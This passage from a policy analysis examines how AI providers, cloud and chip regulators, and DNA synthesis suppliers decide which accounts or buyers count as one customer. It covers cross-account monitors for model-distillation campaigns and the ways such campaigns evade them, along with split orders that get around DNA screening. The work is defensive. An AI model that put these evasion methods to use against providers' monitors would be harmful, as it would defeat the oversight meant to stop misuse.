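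The damage grows quickly if the provider chains links, so that when A matches B and B matches C, all three count as one actor. In 1960 the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi described what happens as random links accumulate. With an average of half a link per account, the average account belongs to a cluster of two, including itself. At 0.9 links the average is ten. One link per account is the threshold beyond which a single giant cluster forms. Above it, the share *S* of all accounts in that cluster satisfies

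*S* = 1 − e^(−*cS*),

where *c* is the average number of wrong links per account. If *c* is 2, *S* is about 0.8. The provider would have concluded that 800,000 strangers were one actor, because of an error rate of two in a million.

These cluster sizes assume that every unrelated pair of accounts has the same chance of a false match, independently of every other pair. The expected number of wrong links depends only on the average error rate, but the threshold for a giant cluster requires something close to independence. In practice, false matches bunch together. If a provider links accounts that share a network address, 2,000 students behind one campus address will produce about 2 million wrong links, though the damage is limited because they all fall within one campus. But if one student also works at a local company, a provider that chains links may join the whole campus to the company.

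False matches can link honest users to a real network. Suppose that one reseller holds 20,000 of the million accounts and the provider has identified all of them. Each of the other 980,000 accounts then has 20,000 chances of a false match with the network. With a false-match rate of one in a million per comparison, the provider makes about 19,600 wrong links, and so connects nearly as many unrelated accounts to the network as the reseller has. At one in a billion, it makes about 20.

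With the higher error rate, following links one step further would bring in almost as many unrelated accounts again, so a provider needs a rule for when to stop. It could add an account only if it matches at least two accounts already known to belong to the network. In the example, this would reduce the unrelated accounts from about 19,400 to about 190. A real member would often still be added, because it would match many others.

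That calculation also assumes that the matches are independent. A student who shares an address with one member of the network may share it with fifty, so fifty matches of the same kind may be no stronger evidence than one. Requiring different kinds of evidence is safer. If payment evidence and content evidence each wrongly match one pair in 10,000, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong for only one pair in 100 million. Across the million accounts, requiring both would produce about 5,000 wrong links, compared with 50 million from either test alone.

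### Monitors that read across accounts

Anthropic has built tools to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, but its two reports on the distillation campaigns give no detection or false-alarm rates for these tools. Among published experiments, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a monitor that followed one user's requests across separate conversations, and found that attackers could still often defeat it.

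In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, independent researcher Khilar (2026) tested monitors that read requests across many accounts. Khilar assumed that payment, network and device evidence had failed, leaving the provider only the text of the requests. The data came from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The experiment treated each anonymized IP address as one account, so it could have merged people who shared a connection.

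The monitor turns each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then summarises each account's requests for the week. It compares these summaries with ordinary traffic from the previous four weeks. In the most robust version, the similarity between accounts *a* and *b* is

*R*_ab = (*y*_a · *y*_b) / (|*y*_a| |*y*_b|),

where *y*_a describes how far, and in what direction, account *a* departs from normal traffic after subtracting the change that all accounts share that week. Dividing by the lengths removes the size of each departure, so only its direction counts. The monitor also ignores each account's similarity to itself. One customer with an unusual hobby therefore doesn't stand out, but a group whose interests shift in the same direction does. The monitor picks out the most coordinated group and raises an alarm if its score exceeds a threshold based on earlier weeks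 without a campaign.

Khilar replaced 50 ordinary accounts with 50 that worked together. Each sent about as many requests as a typical user, and together they sent about 1,640 a week. Khilar developed the monitors on earlier data, then fixed their settings and tested them once on 17 later weeks. The three main versions caught a straightforward distillation campaign in 86 to 100 percent of those weeks. Their false-alarm rate was just under 2 percent, against a target of 1 percent, so a provider running weekly checks would get about one false alarm a year. In the earlier data, monitors that evaluated each account separately caught almost nothing.

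When Khilar made the campaigns look more like ordinary traffic, the most robust version caught them in 50 to 96 percent of weeks, and the other two caught none. None of the three reliably caught the hardest campaign to detect.

An alarm also identifies only some of the campaign's accounts. In the earlier data, when one version raised an alarm, 94 to 100 percent of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign. But these were only 12 to 31 percent of the campaign's accounts, or about 6 to 16 of the 50. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would punish few innocent people but leave most of the campaign's accounts active.

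The low false-alarm rate also does not count an important group of honest customers. Khilar simulated a team that used ten accounts to test a model on school mathematics problems. On the later data, the most robust version raised an alarm every week with ten accounts and in 34 percent of weeks with three. It correctly linked the accounts to one team, but the team was evaluating the model, not distilling it. A provider that treats coordination as proof of misuse would ban such customers.

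Khilar also derives a limit on any monitor of this kind. Suppose a group of ordinary users whose requests look statistically identical to a campaign's appears in a share *π* of weeks, independently of other traffic. If the monitor's false-alarm rate is at most *α*, it can detect the campaign in at most *α*/*π* of weeks. With a false-alarm limit of 1 percent and a lookalike group in one week out of five, the best possible detection rate is 5 percent. Relayed traffic like Moonshot's may come close to matching ordinary traffic in this way, because real customers wrote the requests. Khilar did not simulate relayed traffic, and a reseller that mixes many customers in one account might still leave a recognisable pattern.

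The high detection rates depend on the campaign making up an unrealistically large share of accounts. The 50 accounts were at least 14 percent of the accounts in each test, whereas the 20,000 in the example above are 2 percent of a million. At shares of 2.5 percent or less, Khilar found no monitor that both detected campaigns well and kept false alarms near the target. The data also came from consumer chats, which may differ considerably from API traffic.

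The monitor did much better when Khilar gave it 30 percent of a campaign's accounts to start from. It then used the similarity between accounts to recover 96 to 100 percent of all the accounts in the campaign. The test favored the monitor, since Khilar also supplied the size of the campaign and set the threshold with the test data. Still, the result suggests that a provider should first identify some accounts through payments, networks or metadata, and then use the content of requests to look for the rest.

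A provider can also test a suspected link between accounts by slowing them down and checking whether their work moves elsewhere. Khilar simulated doing this to a flagged group at randomly chosen times. The test exposed every simulated campaign that reassigned its work, but it also flagged 82 to 98 percent of honest teams with backup accounts. It would also slow the service for any innocent customer in the group. The simulated test needed twelve weeks, and a campaign might be over by then.

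### Sharing evidence between companies

Other AI companies and cloud providers can supply some of the accounts that such a search starts from. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities, and that partners had confirmed some of its attributions. It didn't identify the partners or describe the indicators. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies compare activity across model providers, cloud platforms and API aggregators, which give customers access to several companies' models.

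In one of its September cases, Anthropic reported that the Chinese laboratory Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, used another American company's model to solve hacking exercises and Claude to grade the answers. Each company's records would contain only part of the operation. If the two companies compared their records, they could recognise one actor and add up its use of both models.

Sharing evidence would also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly listed a university's network address as part of a reseller's network, every company that received the list could suspect the university. The university might lose access to several models without learning which company had made the error. Anthropic's descriptions of its sharing include no procedure for correcting a wrong indicator.

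## Customer identification and purchase caps for computing power

Cloud providers' records could help AI companies trace a network of accounts, but cloud providers also have trouble identifying their own customers. They rent out compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. Someone who can't get a restricted model could try to train a similar one on rented machines or buy the chips to do it. US officials and researchers have therefore proposed identity checks for cloud customers and limits on how many chips each buyer may receive.

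It is often unclear who the buyer is. For example, a retail group in São Paulo, Brazil, might want to train a model. Its Chilean subsidiary orders the computing time from a reseller in Singapore, which holds an account with an American cloud company. A start-up in Lima, Peru, then runs the training. The American company sees the reseller's account, but the subsidiary is the purchaser, the start-up is the end user, and the parent company gets the finished model.

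Chip sales raise similar problems. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, notes that separate companies may own a data centre, guard it, own its chips, run its computer security and use its computing power. A seller also can't take the chips back if it has misjudged the buyer, whereas a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time.

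### Identity checks above a compute threshold

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require know-your-customer (KYC) checks on the largest cloud customers. It suggests starting with a threshold set at the amount of computation used to train models such as GPT-4 or Claude 2, which only a handful of models would have reached. The threshold would need regular review because developers keep using more computation and better algorithms let them do more with the same amount.

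A provider can estimate a customer's total from billing records:

operations = number of chips × seconds of use × operations per chip per second

If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, they perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 60 days, which is close to outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the check would lose access.

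The provider would collect proof of incorporation and the names of directors and board members. It would also record the nationality, date of birth, home address and an official identity number for key staff and all beneficial owners. A beneficial owner, under a definition taken from US financial rules, is anyone who has substantial control of the company or owns at least 25 percent of it. The provider would also ask what the compute was for and, where relevant, who was subleasing it.

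Providers would keep these records and report only "high-risk" customers to the government. Possible warning signs include appearing on a US sanctions or export list, having strong ties to a country of concern, having unclear funding, and requesting far more compute than the most advanced models need.

This threshold, like the per-account limits on Claude, can fail when one actor appears as several customers. If the customer in the example divided its work equally among three providers, each would see about 35 percent of a 2 × 10²⁵ threshold, too little to trigger even the first warning. Egan and Heim expect splitting work this way to be difficult, because developers want one large, closely connected cluster and usually have to negotiate such orders with sales staff. They also want providers to compare customers, perhaps by private set intersection, which shows two companies the entries their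 lists share without revealing the rest.

That comparison would catch a company that gave every provider the same tax number, but it would miss two shell companies with different numbers unless the providers also compared owners. Egan and Heim would make providers responsible for noticing when a single entity acts as several customers, but they don't define when two companies with the same owner count as a single entity. They hoped that a new federal register of beneficial owners would help, but the Treasury later exempted companies formed in the United States, which made the register much less useful for this purpose.

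### The 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a check that would have applied to far more customers. It was carrying out a 2021 order from President Trump on identifying cloud customers and a 2023 order from President Biden that added duties concerning resellers and AI training. American providers of rented computing infrastructure would have had to identify all their foreign customers, even small ones, and the customers' beneficial owners. The ownership threshold was again 25 percent, but anyone with substantial control would also have counted as a beneficial owner.

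Foreign resellers would have had to check their own customers. American providers would have had to make sure they did, and stop dealing with any reseller that didn't. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for malicious cyber activity.

In the Brazilian example, the Singapore reseller would have checked the Chilean subsidiary. This is better than recording only the reseller's name, but the American provider would have relied on the reseller to be honest, much as OpenAI relies on an approved company to choose its users.

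A beneficial-owner check can also miss a corporate group. Customers name people on the form, and if the São Paulo parent has thousands of shareholders, perhaps none of them owns 25 percent. The Chilean subsidiary might then list its own executives as the people in control, and a sister company in Mexico might list different ones. The two lists would not show that the companies share a parent. The proposal set no limit on total use, so this would have mattered mainly for investigations.

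Commerce took comments until April 2024 but seems never to have issued a final rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. His own 2021 order remained in force, so the basic identity check still had a legal basis.

### Annual allowances and the ultimate parent

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went beyond customer identification and limited quantities. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions and quotas. The US Commerce Department cited reports that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls.

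Commerce favoured 19 destinations, among them the United States, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. It kept strict restrictions on Macau and on countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. Restrictions on all other destinations fell between these two levels. A company's treatment depended on where it was located and where it and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its group, were headquartered. A Frankfurt subsidiary of the Brazilian group could not use the main exception for German companies, because its parent was headquartered outside the 19 favoured destinations.

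Commerce did not define "ultimate parent" or set an ownership percentage for it. The status of a joint venture with two equal owners, one German and one Brazilian, would therefore have been unclear. The affiliates rule that Commerce adopted later that year did set a 50 percent threshold.

The quotas were measured in total processing performance (TPP), a score that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800. The last column of the table uses that figure to convert each quota into a number of H100s.

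| Route | Whose chips count together | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | One "ultimate consignee" | 26.9 million per calendar year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | All licensed buyers in one country | 790 million in total for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| National verified operator | One approved company in one country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
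| Universal verified operator | A company with its parents and subsidiaries | A percentage of its total | Depends on the company |

The country limit applied to buyers from outside the 19 favoured countries. Small orders do not seem to have counted towards it, because Commerce planned to count only the chips it had licensed, and small orders needed no licence. The main limit on buying chips through small orders was therefore the definition of one recipient.

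### Three subsidiaries that each order the full allowance

Suppose the Brazilian group has subsidiaries in Chile, India and Kenya, and each orders chips totalling 26.9 million TPP in the same year. If each subsidiary is a separate recipient, all three orders qualify and the group receives 80.7 million TPP, or about 5,100 H100s, without a licence. If the group is one recipient, only 26.9 million TPP qualifies and the other 53.8 million needs a licence.

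Commerce's explanation of the rule supports the first reading. It describes the ultimate consignee as "the entity that has ownership over the items", which would normally mean the subsidiary that bought them. But the legal text of the small-order exception defines the term as "the ultimate parent entity that has ultimate ownership over the items", which means all three subsidiaries share one allowance under that definition.

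The legal definition should prevail over a looser explanation, and the rest of the rule suggests that the difference was deliberate. In the exception for favoured destinations, two sections earlier, the ultimate consignee is the entity that owns the items. Commerce added the words about the ultimate parent only where it set an annual allowance.

However, another clause bars small orders if the ultimate consignee "has an ultimate parent company" in Macau or an embargoed country. Those words would be redundant if the consignee were always the ultimate parent. The redundancy looks more like careless drafting than a reason to ignore an express definition, but an exporter who read only the explanation could have made an honest mistake.

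Whether subsidiaries have separate allowances or share one matters more for larger groups. With separate allowances, a group with 30 subsidiaries could have received 807 million TPP in one year, more than the licensed quota for a whole country over three years. A shared allowance prevents this split error but restricts subsidiaries that work independently. A hospital-software company and a mining company with the same parent would have had to divide about 1,700 chips between them. This merge error is fairly mild because either company could still apply for a licence.

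Even with a clear definition, Commerce relied on buyers to count what they received. Before shipping, the exporter had to get a certificate that the recipient had not already received 26.9 million TPP that year. In its explanation, Commerce said the certificate should also confirm that the new order would not take the recipient over the limit, but it left this out of the legal text. On 2 January, three exporters could therefore each have held a truthful certificate for the same group, which had not received anything yet, even if their combined orders would exceed the limit.

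Exporters also had to notify Commerce before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, so the agency would have had advance notice of all three orders. But it needed to know that the subsidiaries shared a parent to add the orders up. The allowance also reset each January, so a group could have received one full allowance in late December and another a few days later.

Another provision let an owner based in a favoured destination count chips against their operator's allowance. If an American cloud company owned chips that a Kenyan firm ran, it could count them against the Kenyan firm's allowance instead of its own. This makes sense if the operator is the one that needs watching. But an owner with 20 operators would have had up to 20 additional allowances, provided the operators were not part of the same group.

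### Limits for verified operators

Large data-centre companies could apply for verified status, which the Bureau of Industry and Security called "validated end-user" authorisation. A company from a favoured destination could get one universal authorisation for most of the world. The company could then place no more than 25 percent of its total AI computing power outside the favoured destinations, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside them. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total AI computing power in the United States.

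The total included chips owned by the company's parents and subsidiaries. Including them could loosen the limit, although combining companies usually makes a limit stricter. A company with 100,000 equally powerful chips could place 25,000 outside the favoured destinations. If its parent owned another 100,000, all in the United States, the total would be 200,000 and the limit would rise to 50,000.

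The wording, "subsidiary and parent entities", left some doubt about sister companies, which are subsidiaries of the parent but not of the company itself. Commerce expressly included "other subsidiaries of the same parent" in the same rule's exception for chip manufacturers.

Other companies could seek a national authorisation, which covered a single country and carried the rising quota in the table. Several authorised companies could operate in the same country, each with its own quota. The text does not clearly require two authorised sister companies to share a quota. Commerce would have had the information to identify such companies, because each operator had to report its own chips and those of its parents and subsidiaries every six months.

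Commerce also examined the owner and the operator of the chips separately. If they were different companies, both needed authorisation. National operators had to report their current customers, which gave the government some information about who was using the chips.

The rule's broadest test for treating separate parties as one applied to investors. Verified operators had to report shareholders and lenders from embargoed countries, but stakes below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower, were exempt if the company was listed on a stock exchange in one of the favoured destinations. Commerce added together the stakes of investors who were affiliated or had "formal or informal arrangements to act in concert", and those of bodies under the same government. Three funds with 0.4 percent each would therefore lose the exemption if they had agreed to vote together, even without a common owner.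 Commerce did not apply this concerted-action test to chip purchases.

### Withdrawal and the remaining controls

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime. Commerce said the rule would have held back American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Commerce did not specifically criticize the rule's method of adding up small orders.

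Commerce promised a replacement for the Diffusion Rule, but no comparable system of worldwide quotas seems to have followed. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved certain chip exports to China and Macau, which the rule had left under strict controls, to case-by-case review. It did not restore the small-order allowance for buyers elsewhere. Older controls on companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country did not depend on the Diffusion Rule, so the parent test for who may buy remained after the caps ended.

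Remote use is still a gap, since a company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent one in another country. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give Commerce authority over such use, but the bill had not become law by the time of the June order on Claude. If it becomes law, Commerce will probably have to decide whether the regulated user is the account holder, the reseller's customer or the company that receives the trained model.

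Egan and Heim opposed an earlier bill that would have banned remote use of controlled chips by people in China and Macau. They argued that a complete ban would cost American cloud companies business and push Chinese developers towards other suppliers, while monitored access would let the government see the largest projects and stop the dangerous ones.

Enforcement agencies can already treat two names as one buyer when they have the evidence. In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design tools, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales connected to China's National University of Defense Technology. The university was on a US restricted list, but Cadence's records listed the customer as "Central South CAD Center". Prosecutors treated the centre as an alias for the university, and cited an email in which a sales manager told colleagues to write the university's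 name only in Chinese characters. The case involved design tools and no purchase cap, and few investigators will find evidence this direct.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking chips as well as buyers, through a global registry, a record of each transfer and checks on a chip's location after sale. The proposal is meant to let governments halt large training runs altogether, which is much more ambitious than a purchase cap. A registry could reveal that several buyers' chips had ended up in one building, but the building might be a shared data centre with unrelated tenants.

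### Cost, privacy and foreign providers

Identity checks can become expensive, as they have for banks. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions in the United States spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. They argue that their own scheme would apply to only a few customers of large cloud companies, who already have most of the documents because their banks require them. This argument is convincing for a threshold at the scale of GPT-4, but much less so for the 2024 proposal, which would have covered small foreign accounts too.

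Commerce expected the Diffusion Rule to add only about 800 filings. That figure measures paperwork and gives little indication of the cost of delayed orders or lost sales. A company would also have had to track purchases by every subsidiary, which is easy for a small group and much harder for a conglomerate that lets each business buy its own equipment.

The privacy objection is partly about what customers do with the machines. Egan and Heim answer that providers can count chip-hours and see how the chips are connected without reading code or data. Those measurements are enough to apply a compute threshold, but they are weaker evidence of purpose, because training a model and running one can both use many chips. Some providers offer "confidential computing", which prevents them from seeing a customer's work. The scheme would still collect home addresses and identity numbers from owners who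 may never use the account, and sharing customer lists between providers would increase the harm from a leak.

Egan and Heim accept that checks required only in the United States could eventually drive customers to foreign providers, so they want other countries to adopt similar ones. They would begin with diplomacy, but they note that the United States could also put pressure on foreign providers by withholding chips. The Diffusion Rule relied on that pressure more directly. It covered many foreign-made chips produced with American technology, so a provider in a middle-tier country would have needed American permission to build a large cluster.

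This would have made it harder to escape the rules by changing providers, at least while the best chips depended on American technology. But it also meant telling friendly governments how many chips their countries could have, one of the reasons Commerce gave for abandoning the rule. A KYC threshold for very large customers would probably meet less resistance abroad than national quotas. Providers in different countries would still need to recognise the same customer, and the published proposals give them no common rule for deciding when two affiliates count as one customer.

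## Customer screening for synthetic DNA

DNA suppliers were checking who their customers were long before AI developers had access tiers. A researcher sends a supplier a genetic sequence, and the supplier makes the DNA and ships it. Short pieces can arrive within 24 hours and gene-length pieces in about a week, according to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025). Most orders are for ordinary research, but someone could use the DNA to make a pathogen or toxin. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, introduced common checks in 2009, and the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) followed with guidance in 2010.

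### The sequence check and the customer check

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes screening from a supplier's point of view. The supplier compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a "sequence of concern", it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

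Customer screening is necessary because a vaccine laboratory may need the same sequence as someone planning an attack. AI developers have access tiers for the same reason, and they also have to decide whom they are vetting. A DNA supplier's mistake is harder to correct, though, because the supplier can't recall DNA that a customer has already used or passed on.

One order may involve several people. Suppose a doctoral student needs part of a virus for a vaccine project. She chooses the sequence, her university's purchasing office pays a distributor, the distributor orders from the supplier, and a colleague does the experiment.

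| Role | In the example | What the supplier may see | Counterpart in AI access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person ordering | The student | A name, if the distributor passes it on | The person who writes the request |
| Institution paying | The university | A billing record, or nothing | The company that signs the contract |
| End user | The colleague | Often nothing | Whoever uses the answer |
| Intermediary | The distributor | An account and a delivery address | A reseller |

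The 2024 US framework defined a customer as an "individual or entity (such as an institution)" that orders DNA from a supplier or buys a synthesis machine, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *For Customers*. If a student's order goes through a university and then a distributor, the distributor is the supplier's customer on a literal reading. If the university orders directly, the customer could be the student or the university.

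HHS guidance from 2023 extends the checks beyond the first buyer. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the department's preparedness office (ASPR), says that customers, users, suppliers and third-party vendors should all verify anyone to whom they pass a sequence of concern, and keep a record of the transfer. If the student gave a sample to another laboratory, she would have to check that laboratory's legitimacy too. Unlike OpenAI's Daybreak terms, the DNA guidance therefore follows the product, but it relies on the person giving the sample away to check the recipient.

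### The American and British rules of 2024

The White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024) required life science researchers, as a condition of federal funding, to buy from suppliers that followed its screening rules. The government relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they did.

Suppliers had to verify that a customer was legitimate when an order contained a sequence of concern or when the customer bought a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's summary, the check covered the individual customer, among other things, so affiliation with a well-known university was not enough. A September 2024 revision removed the customer check for sequences that met the definition of a sequence of concern but posed no known risk.

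The framework drew its customer checks from HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023). That guidance recommended keeping records of sequences of concern and their transfers for at least three years, according to ASPR's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The customer check began only when an ordered sequence was flagged as suspicious, so a supplier could fill other orders without establishing much about the buyer. This spared most researchers paperwork but left suppliers with less evidence for recognising the same buyer later.

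In Britain, DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) set baseline expectations for everyone who supplies, uses or transfers synthetic DNA or the machines that make it, so it applies beyond the first buyer. A minister confirmed in February 2026 that the guidance was voluntary, according to Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026). The government has commissioned RAND Europe to study how far users and suppliers have adopted screening since the guidance was published.

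In an authorised test of voluntary screening that researchers reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order that should have raised concern. Suppliers also criticise the system. Gammack, who wants binding rules, calls it "largely an honor system" and points out that a company that skips screening may win an order that a careful competitor turned down.

### The American policy of November 2026

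ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records that President Trump ordered federal agencies in May 2025 to revise or replace the framework. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

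Researchers with federal life sciences funding will then have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, to a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. According to NTI, suppliers must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years.

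CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research organisations, lists know-your-customer verification as a separate duty and doesn't limit it to orders with suspicious sequences. If NIST's standards confirm that verification applies to every order, suppliers will hold identity records for harmless orders too, and will be better able to link those orders to later ones.

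The CITI Program adds that suppliers, manufacturers and third-party vendors must meet the requirements "individually or jointly". In the student's case, the distributor could check the university while the supplier had the sequence screened. That is sensible if they share what they learn. Otherwise, the distributor may know only about the customer, and the supplier only about the sequence.

A benchtop machine separates the buyer from the user even more. The manufacturer may check a university once, and then dozens of people can use the machine for years. The new policy requires the machine to refuse any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. This checks every sequence, but it doesn't by itself identify who is using the machine. The policy also covers only new machines. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins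 worries about the many already in use, because the government encourages manufacturers to buy them back but doesn't require it.

The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are not covered. A supplier with both covered and uncovered customers may decide to screen everyone, and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes that many will. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

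### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate in January 2026. The bill would have the Commerce Department write binding rules requiring suppliers to screen orders and verify identities. It would apply to all suppliers that sell to American customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The maximum civil penalty would be $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*.

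The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. In mid-November NTI was still urging Congress to combine the two bills and pass them early in the next session. It wanted the combined bill to explicitly cover resellers, which would make it less likely that neither the supplier's duties nor the customer's apply to a distributor. California's legislature has also considered a bill.

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would impose duties on companies that sell certain sequences and synthesis equipment. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree on the text before it becomes law. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares American efforts with those in Britain, the EU and New Zealand. It argues that American rules could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American laboratories.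 That seems plausible for large exporters, but American rules give a foreign supplier that serves only its home market no reason to change.

### When a university vouches for its researchers

A supplier in another country can't easily tell from a student's passport and credit card whether her project is real, so it often has to ask her institution. It usually contacts her supervisor or the biosafety officer, who oversees the safety of the institution's biological work. The officer can confirm that the student works in a particular laboratory, that the university has approved the project and that the laboratory has suitable containment.

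But the officer can't guarantee what the student will do with the DNA. Vouching also works badly for people outside large institutions. A two-person start-up may have no such officer, and if it appoints one of its founders, the applicant is vouching for itself. An independent scientist may have a good publication record but no employer to confirm the purpose of an order. If suppliers insist on institutional approval, they will turn away some honest people because of where they work.

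The 2026 policy gives universities a strong reason to supervise purchases. A violation can lead to an immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility for federal money, and NTI notes that a single researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. If one of a university's 300 laboratories buys DNA from an unapproved supplier, the other 299 could lose their funding too.

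One argument for holding the institution responsible is that it controls the purchasing system and could block unapproved suppliers. Fining only the laboratory would give the university less reason to fix that system. But cutting off the university's federal money for five years would be a severe merge error if it had reasonable controls and a researcher evaded them. The word "can" allows officials to treat such a case differently.

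Universities may respond by sending all orders through one central office. This would make it easier to add up the university's purchases, but the supplier might see only the office's name. The university would then have to record who requested each order. Esvelt expects the policy to add greatly to biosafety officers' work. An officer with several hundred requests to confirm may not examine any of them closely.

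### Orders from more than one supplier

A supplier can compare a new order with the customer's earlier ones, but it can't see what the customer bought from competitors. Suppliers compete for the same laboratories and have little reason to share customer lists. Orders may also reveal which drug a company is developing. Esvelt warns that the 2026 policy leaves room for a buyer to spread purchases among suppliers so that none of them sees the full, dangerous combination. This would be a split error even if every supplier had correctly identified its customer.

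The total quantity means little for DNA orders, unlike for chips or AI requests. A thousand harmless orders are normally still harmless, but two orders may matter if they contain parts of the same sequence of concern. A system that works across suppliers therefore has to establish that the sequences are related and that the buyers are connected.

Suppose 40 laboratories at 20 universities, two at each, study the same virus, and each orders a different part of it. A system that compared only sequences would find

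40 × 39 / 2 = 780

related pairs, all of them innocent. If it also required both orders to come from the same university, only 20 pairs would remain. If it required the same named person, there would be none, but it would also miss two colleagues who ordered separately for a joint project. The unit that produces the fewest false alarms is also the easiest to split.

*Securing Commercial Nucleic Acid Synthesis* recommends a database of order information and asks how suppliers or third parties could detect a suspicious order that someone has split. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the Senate bill would require suppliers to support "privacy-preserving split-order detection".

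In one possible design, suppliers would submit a code derived from each customer's identifying details instead of the customer's name. The system would alert suppliers only when codes matched and the sequences were related. An ordinary hash, a fixed formula that turns text into a code, would give weak protection because anyone with a list of scientists could run every name through the formula and look for matches. A secret key divided among several organisations would prevent this, as long as they didn't combine their parts.

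Even a secure system would need consistent identity data. If one supplier recorded a customer's full name and another used an initial, the codes wouldn't match. Looser matching would find more of these cases but would also mistake more people with similar names for each other. A system could use credentials that hide people's names and limit how many each person can hold, but someone would have to issue them.

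It could be simpler for the verified screening services to compare orders, since one that screens for 20 suppliers may be able to check all their orders together without the suppliers exchanging anything. But a buyer's suppliers may use different services. Under the 2026 policy, these services will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so the government will also see reports from many suppliers, but those reports will omit orders that looked harmless individually.

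Choosing a period for the comparison is also hard. A limit on AI requests can reset each month, but DNA keeps for years in a freezer. The eight-year records should help an investigator reconstruct purchases after a suspicion arises. Continuously comparing eight years of orders would catch more, but it would also cost more and produce more accidental matches.

Shared records would have other drawbacks. Gammack says that screening already costs money, delays some orders and occasionally makes a company turn away business. A central database would also attract thieves and, like the indicators that AI companies share, could spread a mistake about an honest customer from one supplier to the next.

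The biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio has set goals for 2030 that show how hard it is to balance screening with access. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, while access stays cheap and easy for legitimate buyers. They also want policies to leave bad actors unsure which suppliers might let an order through. The American policy may work against this last goal, because the government will publish a list of approved suppliers. Honest laboratories need the list to know where to buy, but anyone can also use it to see which companies have not been approved.

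### Who may use restricted biological AI tools

AI developers have borrowed the idea of a legitimate scientific customer for their own biological tiers, but they define the eligible user differently. For biological research, OpenAI requires both the person and the institution to qualify. By the time it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI had described a special access programme for vetted "customers" and said it would consider their biosafety controls, security and intended use. Those criteria suit a laboratory or company better than a scientist working alone. Anthropic introduced stronger biological safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and kept the option of relaxing them for vetted users.

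Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. Since November 2024, researchers have been able to request the model's weights for non-commercial work. The terms let a recipient share the weights within their own organisation, so one successful request can serve many colleagues. The restriction on commercial use suggests that DeepMind was protecting its business at least as much as preventing misuse.

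Academic awards can make the head of a laboratory the main gatekeeper, as in the 25-seat workspace that Lavinda examined. The head usually knows the members and their projects better than a university administrator does. But a student who works for two laboratories could hold two seats, and a visitor may keep a seat after leaving unless somebody revokes it.

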